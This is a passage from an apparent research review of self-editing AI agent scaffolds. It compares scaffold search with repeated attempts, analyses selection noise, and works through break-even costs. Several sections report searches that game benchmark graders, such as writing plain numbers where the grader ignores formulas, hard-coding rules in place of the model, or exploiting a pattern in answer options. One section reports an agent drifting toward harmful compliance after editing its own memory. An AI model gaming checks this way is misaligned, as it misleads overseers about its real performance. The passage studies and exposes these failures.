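An older result seems to suggest the opposite. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five leading open-source scaffolds around GPT-4o on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. The best scaffold solved 147 tasks, but at least one of the five solved 184, and *ReCreate* attributes the 37 that the best one missed to its limits. Luck probably explains some of those 37, since five runs of one scaffold would also solve more tasks in total than a single run.

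Reasoning may provide some of the benefit that once came from a scaffold. With GPT-5.4's extended reasoning turned off, the shell-only seed in the *HarnessCompass* experiments solved 51.8% of SWE-bench Verified, and editing the scaffold raised this to 61.0%. AHE's similar seed, with reasoning on, solved 75.2%. The two setups differ in other ways, but the gap between the seeds is more than twice the gain from editing.

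All these comparisons involve programming or command-line work, where a shell gives the model nearly everything it needs. They are weak evidence about settings like E-Ledger's, where the model lacks information it can get only from experience.

### Nobody has measured the value of rewriting the goal

A narrow freeze would fix only the agent's goal and leave its tools, memory and working instructions open to editing. None of the studies discussed here attributes a gain to a rewritten goal, and several don't allow such edits. AHE's editor has a fixed target, pass@1, and may not delete the seed's prompt rules. In *HERA* (2026), the search can change prompts, tools, memory and control logic, but not the task specifications or the scoring rules.

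The edits that searches kept also concern method. In Self-Harness, Zhang and colleagues describe checks that an output file exists, limits on retries, and code that responds to tool errors. Xu and colleagues' prompt file includes the agent's persona, but their ablation removed that file together with the other prompt-related files, so the 1.5-point loss can't be attributed to the persona. E-Ledger's ablation includes an item called "goal judgment", but this is one of the views its search uses to diagnose failures, not a new goal for the agent.

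Benchmarks of this kind could hardly show a benefit from changing the goal. Each task sets a goal and scores the agent on it, so an agent that pursued a different one would normally lose points. Forbidding goal edits should therefore barely lower scores on such tasks. An assistant that works for one person for months might gain something by refining a vague goal, but no experiment here measures that.

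Making a narrow freeze effective is harder, because text outside the goal statement can also change what an agent does. Shao and colleagues' coding agent became much more likely to carry out harmful requests when only strategies from its own work were added to its prompt and its goal stayed the same. Those strategies are the same kind of material as AHE's lessons. A freeze that left memory editable would probably keep much of the gain, but it would also allow behaviour to drift in the same way.

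## Does self-editing beat spending the same compute on more attempts?

Searches often keep edits that make the agent do more work on each task. A retry loop, a final review and a vote among several drafts all add model calls, and more calls can raise the success rate even if the design is otherwise no better. A frozen agent can also make extra attempts, as long as its developer sets the number before release. A ban on self-editing would therefore not remove any part of a gain that comes from extra computation.

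### What extra attempts are worth

Suppose an agent has the same chance p of solving a task on every attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

An agent that succeeds 30% of the time would solve 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, of its tasks within three attempts. That 36-point gain requires no change to prompts or tools, and it equals SICA's gain over its whole search.

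In practice, researchers usually make more than k attempts at each task and work out how often a random set of k would include a success. With three successes in ten attempts, 35 of the 120 possible sets of three contain no success, so pass@3 is 1 − 35/120, or 71%. The simple formula gives 66% because it tends to come out too low when p is only an estimate.

Without tests to pick out the successful attempt, a user has to rely on something weaker, such as a vote. If each attempt has a 30% chance of being right, a vote among three scores only 22% when all wrong attempts give the same answer, which is worse than a single attempt. It scores 36% when wrong attempts all give different answers and ties are broken at random. A weak checker that picks a correct attempt 60% of the time when there is one would score 39%.

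In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured the gap between producing a correct answer and choosing it. On competition maths problems, the share that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved at least once rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. When a vote or a trained scoring model was used to choose the answer, the method that improved most over the same range went from 40.5% to 41.4% correct. On SWE-bench Lite, where hidden tests could identify correct attempts, another model's success rate rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250.

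Voting is also hard to use with agents, because two correct patches or two sensible next steps rarely have the same wording. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026), an agent chose each action on a website by voting among candidates. Its success rate fell from 22.6% with one candidate per step to 15.1% with twenty, probably because equivalent actions with different wording split the vote.

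### What a fair comparison holds equal

The developer pays once for the search that produces an edited scaffold, and then pays for each task the agent does. Suppose the seed scaffold costs $1 per task and the edited one costs $3 (invented figures). A comparison matched on cost per task would give the seed three attempts at each task. If the search cost $3,000 and the agent will do only 1,000 tasks, the search adds another $3 per task, and the seed should get six attempts.

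The comparison also depends on the unit used to measure compute. Two methods can make the same number of model calls but use very different numbers of tokens, since one call may contain a few lines and another a long history. Matching the number of iterations doesn't solve this. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, the full search cost more than twice as much as its fixed-editor control for the same number of iterations.

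Access to test results is harder to match than compute. A self-editing search that uses hidden test results has information that a seed agent sampling without them lacks. Repeated sampling can also get an unfair advantage if tests are used to pick the best of five attempts at the task being scored, since a deployed agent usually wouldn't have those tests. A compute-matched comparison therefore has to give both sides the same feedback, and its result applies only to users who would have that feedback.

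### Five attempts, spent in four ways

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* made such a comparison on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which repairs 28 of the 89 tasks in the previous version. All methods began with the plain scaffold from *Agentic Harness Engineering* (AHE), which has a single shell tool, and had five attempts per task:

- Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts and submits one.
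- Sequential refinement makes them one after another, with a summary of the last attempt in the prompt for the next.
- Scaffold evolution runs AHE for five rounds with one attempt at each task per round, to find a single scaffold for all tasks.
- Single-task revision, which the paper calls "harness scaling", lets the model edit the scaffold after each attempt at a task and then try the same task again.

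The researchers ran each method twice with three models. In one setting nobody could see the test results. The model itself chose among the parallel attempts, and the other methods used their last attempt or last scaffold. The success rates, in percent, were as follows:

| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the seed | 69.9 | 75.3 | 59.4 | 68.2 |
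| Parallel sampling | 74.7 | 79.2 | 62.9 | 72.3 |
| Sequential refinement | 73.0 | 73.0 | 61.8 | 69.3 |
| Scaffold evolution | 71.4 | 69.7 | 61.3 | 67.4 |
| Single-task revision | 76.0 | 78.1 | 61.2 | 71.8 |

Parallel sampling gained 4 points and was the only method that improved all three models by more than 2 points. Single-task revision did about as well, and the half-point difference between them is too small to be meaningful on 89 tasks. Scaffold evolution ended slightly below the seed scaffold, mainly because GPT-5.4 lost more than 5 points. The editor had no test results, so it had to guess which attempts had failed.

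In the other setting, the methods could use the tests to get feedback between attempts and to recognise a success. The next table shows the share of tasks solved at least once in five attempts.

| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel sampling | 84.8 | 87.1 | 74.1 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 90.4 | 93.3 | 77.6 | 87.1 |
| Scaffold evolution | 83.2 | 89.3 | 64.6 | 79.0 |
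| Single-task revision | 89.9 | 88.8 | 78.2 | 85.6 |

In these runs, a single attempt with the seed solved 67.6% of tasks on average, and five independent attempts solved 82%. Five attempts would have solved more than 99% if every task had the same 67.6% chance of success each time, but the agent fails some tasks on nearly every attempt.

Sequential refinement did best, so test results helped more when used to revise the solution than when used to revise the scaffold. Scaffold evolution came last on average, but only because of GPT-5.4 mini. With the two stronger models it was about level with parallel sampling, 1.6 points behind with one and 2.2 points ahead with the other.

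The paper also reports a wider gap in pass@1, 82.0% for parallel sampling against 69.7% for scaffold evolution. These figures are not comparable, because the tests had already chosen the best of five attempts for parallel sampling, while the evolved scaffold had one attempt. It is more useful to compare the 69.7% with the seed scaffold's 67.6%, which shows that the search improved single attempts by about 2 points on the tasks it had searched on. That gain could be chance, since GPT-5.4 mini's score in the unedited seed differed by a similar amount between runs, at 59.4% in one pair and 56.9% in the other.

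Five rounds is a short search; AHE's developers had used ten, with two attempts at each task per round. Doubling the budget to ten attempts, with Opus 4.6 only, changed little without tests. Parallel sampling and single-task revision both scored 73.6%, and scaffold evolution scored 71.9%. With tests, single-task revision solved 94.4% of the tasks at least once, sequential refinement 93.1%, parallel sampling 88.7% and scaffold evolution 86.5%. Much longer searches may do better. In *Evo-Bench* (2026), two models that edited scaffolds kept scoring higher as the limit rose from 24 hours and 10 iterations to 48 hours and 20. But this compares a shorter search with a longer one, so it doesn't show what the seed could have done with the extra time.

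A stronger objection to the design is that it counts all the compute used in the search against the 89 tasks, whereas a developer would spread it over every later use. Parallel sampling needs five attempts on each new task, but a frozen scaffold needs only one. This would favour the search if the scaffold's improvement carried over to new tasks. The researchers tested that by searching on 45 tasks, choosing the winner on 10 and scoring it on the remaining 34. The average success rate was 63.2% both before and after the search.

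Part of the reason is that many edits recorded facts about one task, such as which version of a program to install or how to count the tokens in a particular dataset. A capable agent can often work out such facts during an attempt, so storing them saves time but seldom turns a failure into a success, and they don't help on a different task. The budget left out the compute used to write the edits, which the researchers considered small. Counting it would have made the searches look slightly worse.

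### Games where revising the scaffold won

The same researchers then turned to tasks with more room for improvement. In the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, an agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The score for each level depends on the number of actions a human needs divided by the number the agent needs, squared, so an agent that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25%.

The experiment used VISTA, a hand-built scaffold for these games, and allowed at most 2,000 actions per game. In one version, the scaffold stayed fixed and the agent could only keep playing and revise its strategy. In the others, the agent could also edit parts of the scaffold at any time. The table shows average scores over 25 games.

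| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| VISTA, fixed, without its memory files | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| VISTA, agent edits its memory | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| VISTA, agent edits memory, skills, tools and hooks | 77.5 | 38.2 |

The fully editable version raised the score by about 80% with both models. With Opus 4.8, it did better than the fixed version in 19 games and worse in 4, so a few lucky games don't explain the result.

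In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra had to match small symbols, which it misread. When it could edit only its memory, it tried one combination after another and completed one of six levels in 1,415 actions. When it could also write tools, it wrote one that extracted each symbol's exact pixels. It then found that the symbols matched after rotation or reflection and completed all six levels in 256 actions.

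The budget here limits actions in the game, not computation. Reasoning, reading the screen and running a self-written tool don't count as actions. In another game, Opus 4.8 wrote a program that searched possible move sequences without taking actions in the game, and it finished the last level in 20 actions, where the memory-only version had needed 133. That is an improvement by the game's own standard, but it is not evidence that self-editing does better when both versions get the same number of tokens.

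In a second set of games, five tasks from EdgeBench, the agent had 12 hours to write and improve a program that played a game such as NetHack or ran a simulated theme park. The limit was stricter here because time spent editing the scaffold counted towards the 12 hours, and the agent had to wait during the edits. Compared with leaving them fixed, revising the vendors' own scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, raised the average score from 48.3 to 54.7 with Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4. Revision helped in seven of the ten combinations of game and model.

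These are the best results for editing under any matched budget, and they come from unfamiliar environments with frequent, detailed feedback. They don't directly measure how much performance would be lost by freezing scaffolds. Each agent edited its scaffold for one game and was scored on that game, and a frozen agent could still write a pixel reader or a move-search program as a throwaway script. A stricter freeze that also blocked new tools and notes within a task would probably lower scores a great deal in such games.

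### Splitting a gain into its sources

Instead of comparing methods, *Harness-Delta Attribution* takes a finished scaffold and asks where its gain came from. It needs four scores on the tasks used in the search:

- S₀, the seed's score;
- S₀ˢ, the seed's score when it gets as much computation per task as the edited scaffold, for instance through repeated attempts and a vote;
- S₁, the edited scaffold's score;
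- S₁ⁿ, the edited scaffold's score after someone has disabled the edits that exploit peculiarities of the benchmark.

The gain S₁ − S₀ is then the sum of three parts:

test-time scaling T = S₀ˢ − S₀

overfitting O = S₁ − S₁ⁿ

remainder G = S₁ⁿ − S₀ˢ

Suppose the four scores are 40%, 48%, 65% and 52% (again invented). The gain is 25 points (65 − 40). Extra computation accounts for 8 of them (48 − 40) and overfitting for 13 (65 − 52), so only the remaining 4 could come from a better design. If the edited scaffold uses no more computation than the seed, T, the part of the gain due to extra computation, is zero by definition.

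An AI agent proposes how to match the compute and which edits to disable, and a person reviews both proposals. The reviewer can miss a shortcut, and its effect is then counted in G instead of O. O is therefore a lower bound on overfitting, and G is an upper bound on real improvement.

The researchers applied this to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and search method. The methods were Meta-Harness, AHE and SkillOpt, which edits only a written skill. In 21 cases the gain was statistically significant. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of it and test-time scaling for 14%, which leaves 32%. The averages hide large differences between the benchmarks, shown here in percent of the gain:

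| Benchmark | Cases | Overfitting | Test-time scaling | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulator) | 6 | 89 | 0 | 11 |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice mathematics) | 7 | 83 | 7 | 10 |
| CREATE (finding many varied associations) | 3 | 0 | 75 | 25 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 5 | 6 | 90 |

On LiveMath, 21 of the 35 search questions included the option that another answer is correct but a stronger result can be proven. That option was correct every time it appeared, and all three search methods found this pattern. On ALFWorld, two of the edited scaffolds no longer called the language model and followed hard-coded rules instead.

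CREATE is the clearest case of a gain that could have come from more attempts. It rewards long, varied lists of answers, and Meta-Harness wrote a scaffold that queried Claude Haiku 4.5 twenty times per question. Giving the seed scaffold the same compute recovered 49% of the gain. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the seed scaffold with extra compute beat the edited one.

Editing looks much better on SWE-bench, where 90% of the average gain remained after matching computation per task. This need not conflict with the Terminal-Bench results, because the two studies match different things. *Harness-Delta Attribution* matches only the computation per task and leaves out the computation used by the search. The edited SWE-bench scaffolds mostly used little more computation per task than their seeds, so there was little to match. The remaining gain also includes luck in choosing the winning scaffold. In three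 of the five SWE-bench cases, the entire gain remained. In two of those three, the gain was only four and six tasks out of 48, and both scaffolds did worse than their seeds on held-out tasks.

### Does a search learn from its earlier designs?

Extra computation can also go into producing more designs. The simplest search, called best-of-N, uses a model to generate many scaffolds independently and keeps the best. A more elaborate search is worth its complexity only if it beats best-of-N with the same number of candidates.

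*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025) tested this for Meta Agent Search, using the original models, GPT-4o as the editor and GPT-3.5 inside the agents. It compared three versions of the search over 30 rounds. In the original version, the editor sees every earlier design and its score. In the second, it sees only the seven initial hand-written agents, so each new design is an independent attempt. In the third, it sees the seven best designs so far. The table gives held-out scores, averaged over three runs.

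| Benchmark | Best hand-written agent | Editor sees all designs | Editor sees no earlier designs | Editor sees the best seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| MGSM | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| GPQA | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

Scores were higher on every benchmark when the editor saw none of the earlier designs than when it read all of them, but only the difference on MGSM is large, and scores there varied by several points between runs. Showing the editor a selection of earlier designs worked about as well as showing it none. Each round also used more compute as the archive grew, because the editor had to read a longer prompt.

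Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared Meta Agent Search and a newer system, ShinkaEvolve, with best-of-N over 50 designs. The task was to design scaffolds that answer competition maths questions with at most ten calls to GPT-4.1-nano. When they retested the winners ten times, ShinkaEvolve's scaffold and the one from best-of-N were indistinguishable. On the held-out questions, all the scaffolds found by search did worse than asking the model five or ten times and taking a vote, which a developer could have written in a few lines without any search. With more careful testing during its search, best-of-N produced a scaffold that roughly equalled the ten-answer vote.

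Other results favour searches that build on earlier work. Lee and colleagues gave every method the same number of scaffold evaluations in a text classification experiment, and Meta-Harness beat two other program searches by more than 10 points. Its editor was a much stronger model than GPT-4o and could look up the logs it needed instead of receiving the whole archive in its prompt. But methods with equal numbers of evaluations can use different amounts of compute, because the editor also uses compute to read files. In the most demanding experiment, it read a median of 82 files per round.

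The clearest win over best-of-N comes from a search for research ideas rather than scaffolds. In *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang (2026) had GPT-5 propose ways to train a small language model, nanoGPT, to a lower error within a fixed time. A program turned each idea into code and ran it. GPT-5 proposed ideas in batches of 80. After the first batch, it produced some ideas by combining earlier ones that had beaten the baseline, and wrote the rest after reading a sample of earlier results. The search and best-of-N were about equal after 80 ideas, as expected, since the search had no results to learn from yet. The search was ahead at 160 and 240 ideas.

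This shows that a model can learn from its earlier attempts and that independent sampling is not always as good, but it is limited evidence about scaffolds. The comparison covers one model and one training task, and Yang did not test whether the winning ideas work at larger scale or on other data. Both methods tried the same number of ideas, but the search used longer prompts. Feedback may also be better here than it is for scaffolds. Training error is a fairly precise measure, whereas luck can move a scaffold's score on a hundred questions by several points, so an editor that learns from such scores partly learns from noise.

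### When a search pays for itself

El and colleagues also asked how many queries an agent must answer before an automated search becomes worth its price. Let C be the cost of the search, c₀ and c₁ the cost per query before and after it, and p₀ and p₁ the success rates. The seed's cost per correct answer is c₀/p₀. With a perfect checker and independent attempts, this is also the average cost of retrying until an attempt succeeds. After n queries, the edited agent has cost C + n·c₁ and given n·p₁ correct answers. The two are equally good value when

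(C + n·c₁) / (n·p₁) = c₀ / p₀,

and solving for n gives

n = C / (c₀·p₁/p₀ − c₁).

Suppose a search for a better scaffold costs $1,000 and raises the success rate from 40% to 50%, while the cost per query rises from 50 to 55 cents. The original scaffold costs $0.50 / 0.4 = $1.25 per correct answer. The edited scaffold averages 0.5 correct answers per query, which would cost 0.5 × $1.25 = 62.5 cents with the original. It therefore saves 7.5 cents per query, and the search breaks even after about 13,300 queries. If the edited scaffold cost 65 cents per query, the search would never break even. By this measure, an edited scaffold can pay for itself only if its success rate grows by a larger factor than its cost per query.

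In El and colleagues' experiments, the designed agents broke even on only two of the four benchmarks, DROP and MMLU. On both, the version that ignored earlier designs did so after about 15,000 queries. On MGSM, that version raised the score from 38.4% to 51.8%, the largest gain, but its agents were so much more expensive to run that no number of queries would have recovered the cost. The break-even points depend on the prices of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and would be different today.

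Cost per correct answer is the right measure if wrong answers do no harm and users can recognise the right ones. If a single correct answer is valuable and retries are useless, a more expensive scaffold can still be worthwhile. The search pays off once n·[(p₁ − p₀)·v − (c₁ − c₀)] exceeds C, where v is the value of a solved task. If v is $10, the scaffold above that cost 65 cents per query and never broke even would pay for itself after about 1,200 queries.

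The 2026 searches in *Beneath the Surface* also had mixed results. HyperAgents with Codex raised the cost per attempt on Terminal-Bench 2 by 25% but the score by only 4%, so its search would never pay for itself in cost per correct answer. AHE with MiniSWE raised the score and saved money, so its search would pay for itself sooner than the savings alone imply, if users' tasks resemble those in the benchmark.

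## How much of a reported gain survives repeated measurement?

The break-even calculations above treat the success rates before and after a search as known, but they are estimates. A search scores many scaffolds and reports the highest score. Even when the tasks are fair and nobody has cheated, that score is usually too high because of selection noise, the luck in the scores used to pick the winner.

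### The best of 80 equal agents

Suppose a search produces 80 agents that are all equally good, each with a 40% chance of solving any task, and tests each of them on 60 tasks. The standard error of one agent's score, which is roughly how far it tends to fall from the true rate, is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 60) = 0.063,

or about 6 points. The largest of 80 draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, so the best agent will typically score about 55%, which is 15 points too high. The search's log would show a rise from 40% to 55%, although no agent was better than any other.

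Testing the winner a second time corrects this, because its new score will average 40%. The developer can also reduce the luck before choosing by attempting each task eight times instead of once. That would cut the standard error to 2.2 points and how much luck typically inflates the winner's score to about 5 points. But repeating the same 60 tasks doesn't reveal overfitting, so the final score should still come from held-out tasks.

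*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* proves a general limit. If a search keeps the best of K candidates and each score has noise of size s, the winner's average excess is at most

s × √(2 ln K).

The limit is 19 points for the 80 agents. Testing ten times as many agents would raise it to only 23 points, while giving each of the 80 agents four times as many attempts would halve it.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's rise from 20% to 50% is too large to come from picking the luckiest score among many agents. A score of 20% on its full test of 200 tasks has a standard error of about 2.8 points. Even if all 80 agents had taken that test and none had been better than the seed agent, the best would typically have scored about 27%.

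### Repeating 1,030 searches

In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) measured how much luck there is in real searches across seven methods and six models. Four of the methods edit only text: GEPA rewrites a prompt, SkillOpt-Lite and Trace2Skill write skills, and ReasoningBank collects lessons in a memory. The other three are Meta-Harness, AHE and HarnessLens, and the last of these edits instructions, skills and tool descriptions. Zeng and colleagues ran each search 8 or 16 times and tested each result 8 or 16 times on held-out tasks, for a total of 1,030 searches and over 2.1 million attempts at test tasks.

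Zeng and colleagues also retested versions from searches that GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite had made on Terminal-Bench 2.1. During the searches, each version attempted 18 validation tasks once, and scores rose by 6.9 to 9.0 points. When the same versions attempted each of those tasks eight times, the change from the starting version was between +0.4 and −3.2 points. With 18 tasks, each success is worth 5.6 points, so the apparent gain consisted of one or two lucky successes.

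A comparison between two methods involves two kinds of noise. Let σ be the standard deviation of the score when the same finished scaffold takes the test repeatedly, and τ the standard deviation in true quality among scaffolds from repeated searches. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ between two methods, at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs about

N = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (τ² + σ²) / Δ²

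searches, if each result takes the test once. On Terminal-Bench the two kinds of noise together have a typical standard deviation of 4.1 points. Detecting a lead of 3.4 points would therefore take 2 × 7.84 × 16.8 / 11.6, or about 23 searches per method. The next table gives the number for four benchmarks and three sizes of lead.

| Benchmark | Lead of 1.2 points | Lead of 3.4 points | Lead of 6.6 points |
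|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench (editing workbooks) | 33 | 5 | 2 |
| OfficeQA (questions about Treasury documents) | 75 | 10 | 3 |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 152 | 19 | 6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 181 | 23 | 6 |

These leads are typical of published ones. In 171 results from nine papers, the new method beat its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points, and half of the leads were between 1.2 and 6.6 points. None of the results included a variance estimate, and only six were averaged over more than one search. On Terminal-Bench, comparing the four text-editing methods with one search each would identify the best one 33% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess.

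A developer who wants to freeze one finished scaffold has an easier problem. The result of the next search doesn't matter, so τ drops out of the formula, and the developer can test the scaffold against the seed as often as the budget allows.

AHE's developers reported a gain of 7.3 points on Terminal-Bench 2 from a single search. Averaged over eight searches by Zeng and colleagues, AHE's scaffolds scored 4.1 points below their seed with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 0.8 below with GPT-5.6 Luna and 4.8 above with GPT-5.6 Terra. These searches were shorter than the original and used far fewer training tasks, but Zeng and colleagues scored the scaffolds on 53 held-out tasks.

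### One sentence can replace a search

On some benchmarks, searches over prompts and skills have raised scores by 10 to 40 points, far more than luck would explain. Zeng and colleagues examined the largest gains on twelve benchmarks with three models. On eight of the benchmarks, they found evaluation shortcuts, behaviours that raise the score because of how the benchmark is graded, without improving the work.

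In SpreadsheetBench, the agent fills in cells of a workbook. The grader released with one of the methods read the cells without calculating their formulas, so it counted every formula as an empty cell. Writing plain numbers therefore scored better, and the searches found this rule. When Zeng and colleagues added the rule to the unedited prompt as a single sentence, GPT-5.6 Luna's score rose by 39.9 points, slightly more than the 38.4 points from a full search. With a grader that calculates formulas, the gain from the search fell to 5.9 points.

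The next table shows gains for GPT-5.6 Luna, in points.

| Benchmark | Flaw in the released version | Full search | One added sentence | Full search, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | Formulas count as empty cells | 38.4 | 39.9 | 5.9 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | Only a bare whole number counts as an answer | 39.5 | 57.8 | 2.5 |
| LiveMathematicianBench | One option is right whenever it appears | 36.8 | 9.7 | −1.2 |
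| OfficeQA | The instruction to give a bare value is missing | 21.1 | 21.4 | −0.1 |
| DocVQA (questions about scanned pages) | Answers must match almost letter for letter | 14.1 | 15.5 | −0.7 |
| HotpotQA (questions that need several articles) | Correct answers in other words count as wrong | 6.7 | 12.6 | 5.5 |

Adding one sentence recovered a median of 90% of the gain across the 27 combinations of model and benchmark where the gain was above 3 points. Fixing the grading cut the median gain from 17.6 to 0.8 points.

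Zeng and colleagues wrote each sentence after reading the finished prompts and skills, and some of the sentences are genuine advice. The one for ALFWorld tells the agent to search a room systematically and not to return to empty places. So the 90% doesn't mean that nine tenths of each gain was spurious. The test shows that a long search for better prompts and skills often yields little more than one useful rule, which a developer could write into a scaffold and freeze.

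In the SpreadsheetBench case, searches reliably found the rule of writing plain numbers instead of formulas only when it raised the score a lot. Under the faulty grader, the rule raised GPT-5.4 nano's score by about 30 points, and all eight SkillOpt-Lite searches found it. Under the repaired grader, it still added about 6 points, because the recalculation program cannot evaluate some formulas. That is only two or three of the 39 validation tasks, and just 2 of 12 new searches ended with an agent that kept the behaviour.

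Some gains remained after the repair. On HotpotQA, GEPA's prompts raised the share of supporting articles retrieved by about 10 points, and on HoVer, a fact-checking benchmark with no known shortcut, better retrieval raised scores by 8 to 13 points. The largest remaining gains came from code edits. On ALFWorld, Meta-Harness and AHE raised the scores of two models by 16 to 32 points, because the seed agent was shown only the last two steps of its history. One search that changed only this setting gained 29 points. The ALFWorld improvement is real, but it again comes from fixing an obvious fault in a weak seed.

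Faulty grading can also make good work look bad. *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* audited 74 tasks from Toolathlon, a tool-use benchmark, chosen because agents often failed them. All 74 reports contained problems with the benchmark, and only 35 also contained supported problems with the agent. Because of how the tasks were chosen, the audit can't show how common such faults are overall. But an agent that learns from these failures may try to correct mistakes it didn't make.

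### Useful edits exist, but searches often miss them

Zeng and colleagues use "resolution" in their title to mean the smallest true improvement that a test can reliably distinguish from noise. They hypothesize that editors propose useful changes, but searches stall because their tests are too coarse to identify them. They examined the two parts of this hypothesis separately, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash on Terminal-Bench.

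To find out whether useful changes exist, they had the model write 100 skills based on its work on 10 tasks, then tested every skill 16 times on each of 10 other tasks. Choosing the highest-scoring skill for each task gives a success rate of 61.8%, compared with 49.2% for an average skill. Most of this difference is selection noise, because the same calculation gave 58.4% in simulations where all 100 skills were equally good. The remaining 3.4 points are evidence that some skills really were better.

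The paper also cites one skill with a 57.5% success rate across all ten tasks, 8.3 points above the average skill, but luck could explain most of that lead. Each skill had 160 attempts, and if every attempt had a 50% chance of success, the best of 100 equally good skills would beat the average by almost 10 points. Uneven task difficulty would reduce that figure only somewhat.

The second part tested several rules for choosing among another 100 skills, based on one or two attempts per skill at each of 11 tasks. Rules that used the test results picked the better of two skills 49% to 50% of the time, and language models that read the full logs did so 45% to 49% of the time, so neither beat chance. This is a hard test because the rules chose separately for each task, while a search usually averages over a validation set. But the re-tested GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite searches averaged over 18 tasks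 and still accumulated no real gain.

When SkillOpt-Lite made 16 attempts at each validation task instead of one, its average final test score rose from 61.4% to 64.4%, and its best from 64.8% to 72.7%. With single attempts, an ordinary version sometimes got a lucky score of, say, 80%. Later versions couldn't beat that score even if they were better, so the search stopped improving within four rounds.

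All this evidence concerns models with fixed weights, and the candidate tests used only one benchmark. The Terminal-Bench searches were small. SkillOpt-Lite ran for three rounds, and the model that did the tasks also wrote the edits. A search with a stronger editor and tests of 60 or 200 tasks, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, should recognise improvements more often. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether their hypothesis applies when a search improves a program with a deterministic score, such as one that must run faster.

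### How far a search overstates its own progress

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied selection noise on simpler tasks, which made it practical to check results against 600 held-out questions. A small Qwen model answers questions by following a written instruction, which it also rewrites. In each round it proposes four rewrites, and the loop keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction on a set of selection questions. The loop reuses the same selection questions for 20 rounds.

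Their analysis extends the case of the 80 equal agents to agents that differ. If true success rates have a standard deviation of s, and each score has independent noise of size e, the real share of the winner's measured lead over the average is

s² / (s² + e²).

Suppose the 80 agents' true rates averaged 40%, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and measurement noise had a standard deviation of 6.3 points. The best agent would appear to be 17 points above average, but only 9 / (9 + 40), or 18%, of that lead would be real, which is about 3 points. In Hu and Tang's data, with 16 selection questions, the share of the lead that was real ranged from 1% to 51%.

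The design and hypotheses of the main study were fixed in writing before the first run. The study covered four combinations of model and task, with eight runs of each version of the loop. With 16 selection questions, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on the held-out ones. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On TREC, where the model sorts questions by type, using more selection questions also raised the held-out gain, from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for the larger one. On GSM8K's maths problems, no version gained more than 3.1 points.

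Hu and Tang then tested GEPA, with the newer Qwen3.5-4B doing the tasks and a larger Qwen model writing the prompts. The next table compares the gains, in points, on GEPA's 16 validation questions and on the held-out questions. Banking77 is a set of bank customers' queries to sort by topic.

| Task and starting prompt | Gain on validation questions | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|
| TREC, simple | 38.8 | 19.2 |
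| Banking77, simple | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K, simple | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| TREC, already optimised | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| Banking77, already optimised | 25.0 | 4.1 |

The GEPA paper reports scores on separate test sets, so this comparison does not discredit its published gains. But it shows that a search's own log can be very misleading, especially when the starting prompt is already good and leaves little to gain.

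Testing on a small set of held-out questions corrects much of the error in a reported gain. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest instructions on 64 questions that the loop had never used for selection. This added about a tenth to the cost of the search and removed the bias on average. Individual estimates were still typically off by 5.7 points, so measuring a gain of a few points would take several hundred questions. Hu and Tang tested only written instructions, not agentic or coding tasks, where results probably vary more between repeated attempts.

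### Demanding stronger evidence for each edit

Most searches use greedy acceptance, which means they accept any edit that raises the score at all. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposed a stricter rule that works like a series of bets. The old and new versions answer the same questions. The stake starts at 1, grows by half when only the new version is right, halves when only the old version is right, and otherwise stays the same. The edit passes once the stake reaches 20.

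Eight wins in a row raise the stake to about 26 (1.5⁸), which is above the required 20. With one loss, the new version needs ten wins. If the edit is no improvement, the bets are at best fair, so the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the test continues. This limit applies to each edit separately, so a run that tries hundreds of useless edits could still accept several.

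ZayxShawn tested the PACE rule on small Qwen2.5 models that edited their own prompts, reusing the same 40 questions to decide which edits to keep and 120 others to check those decisions. In one experiment, the models' answers varied randomly and no large improvement was available. Greedy acceptance kept 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of them showed no improvement on the 120 check questions. PACE kept fewer than one edit per run on average. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy under greedy acceptance, while the larger ones showed no clear decline.

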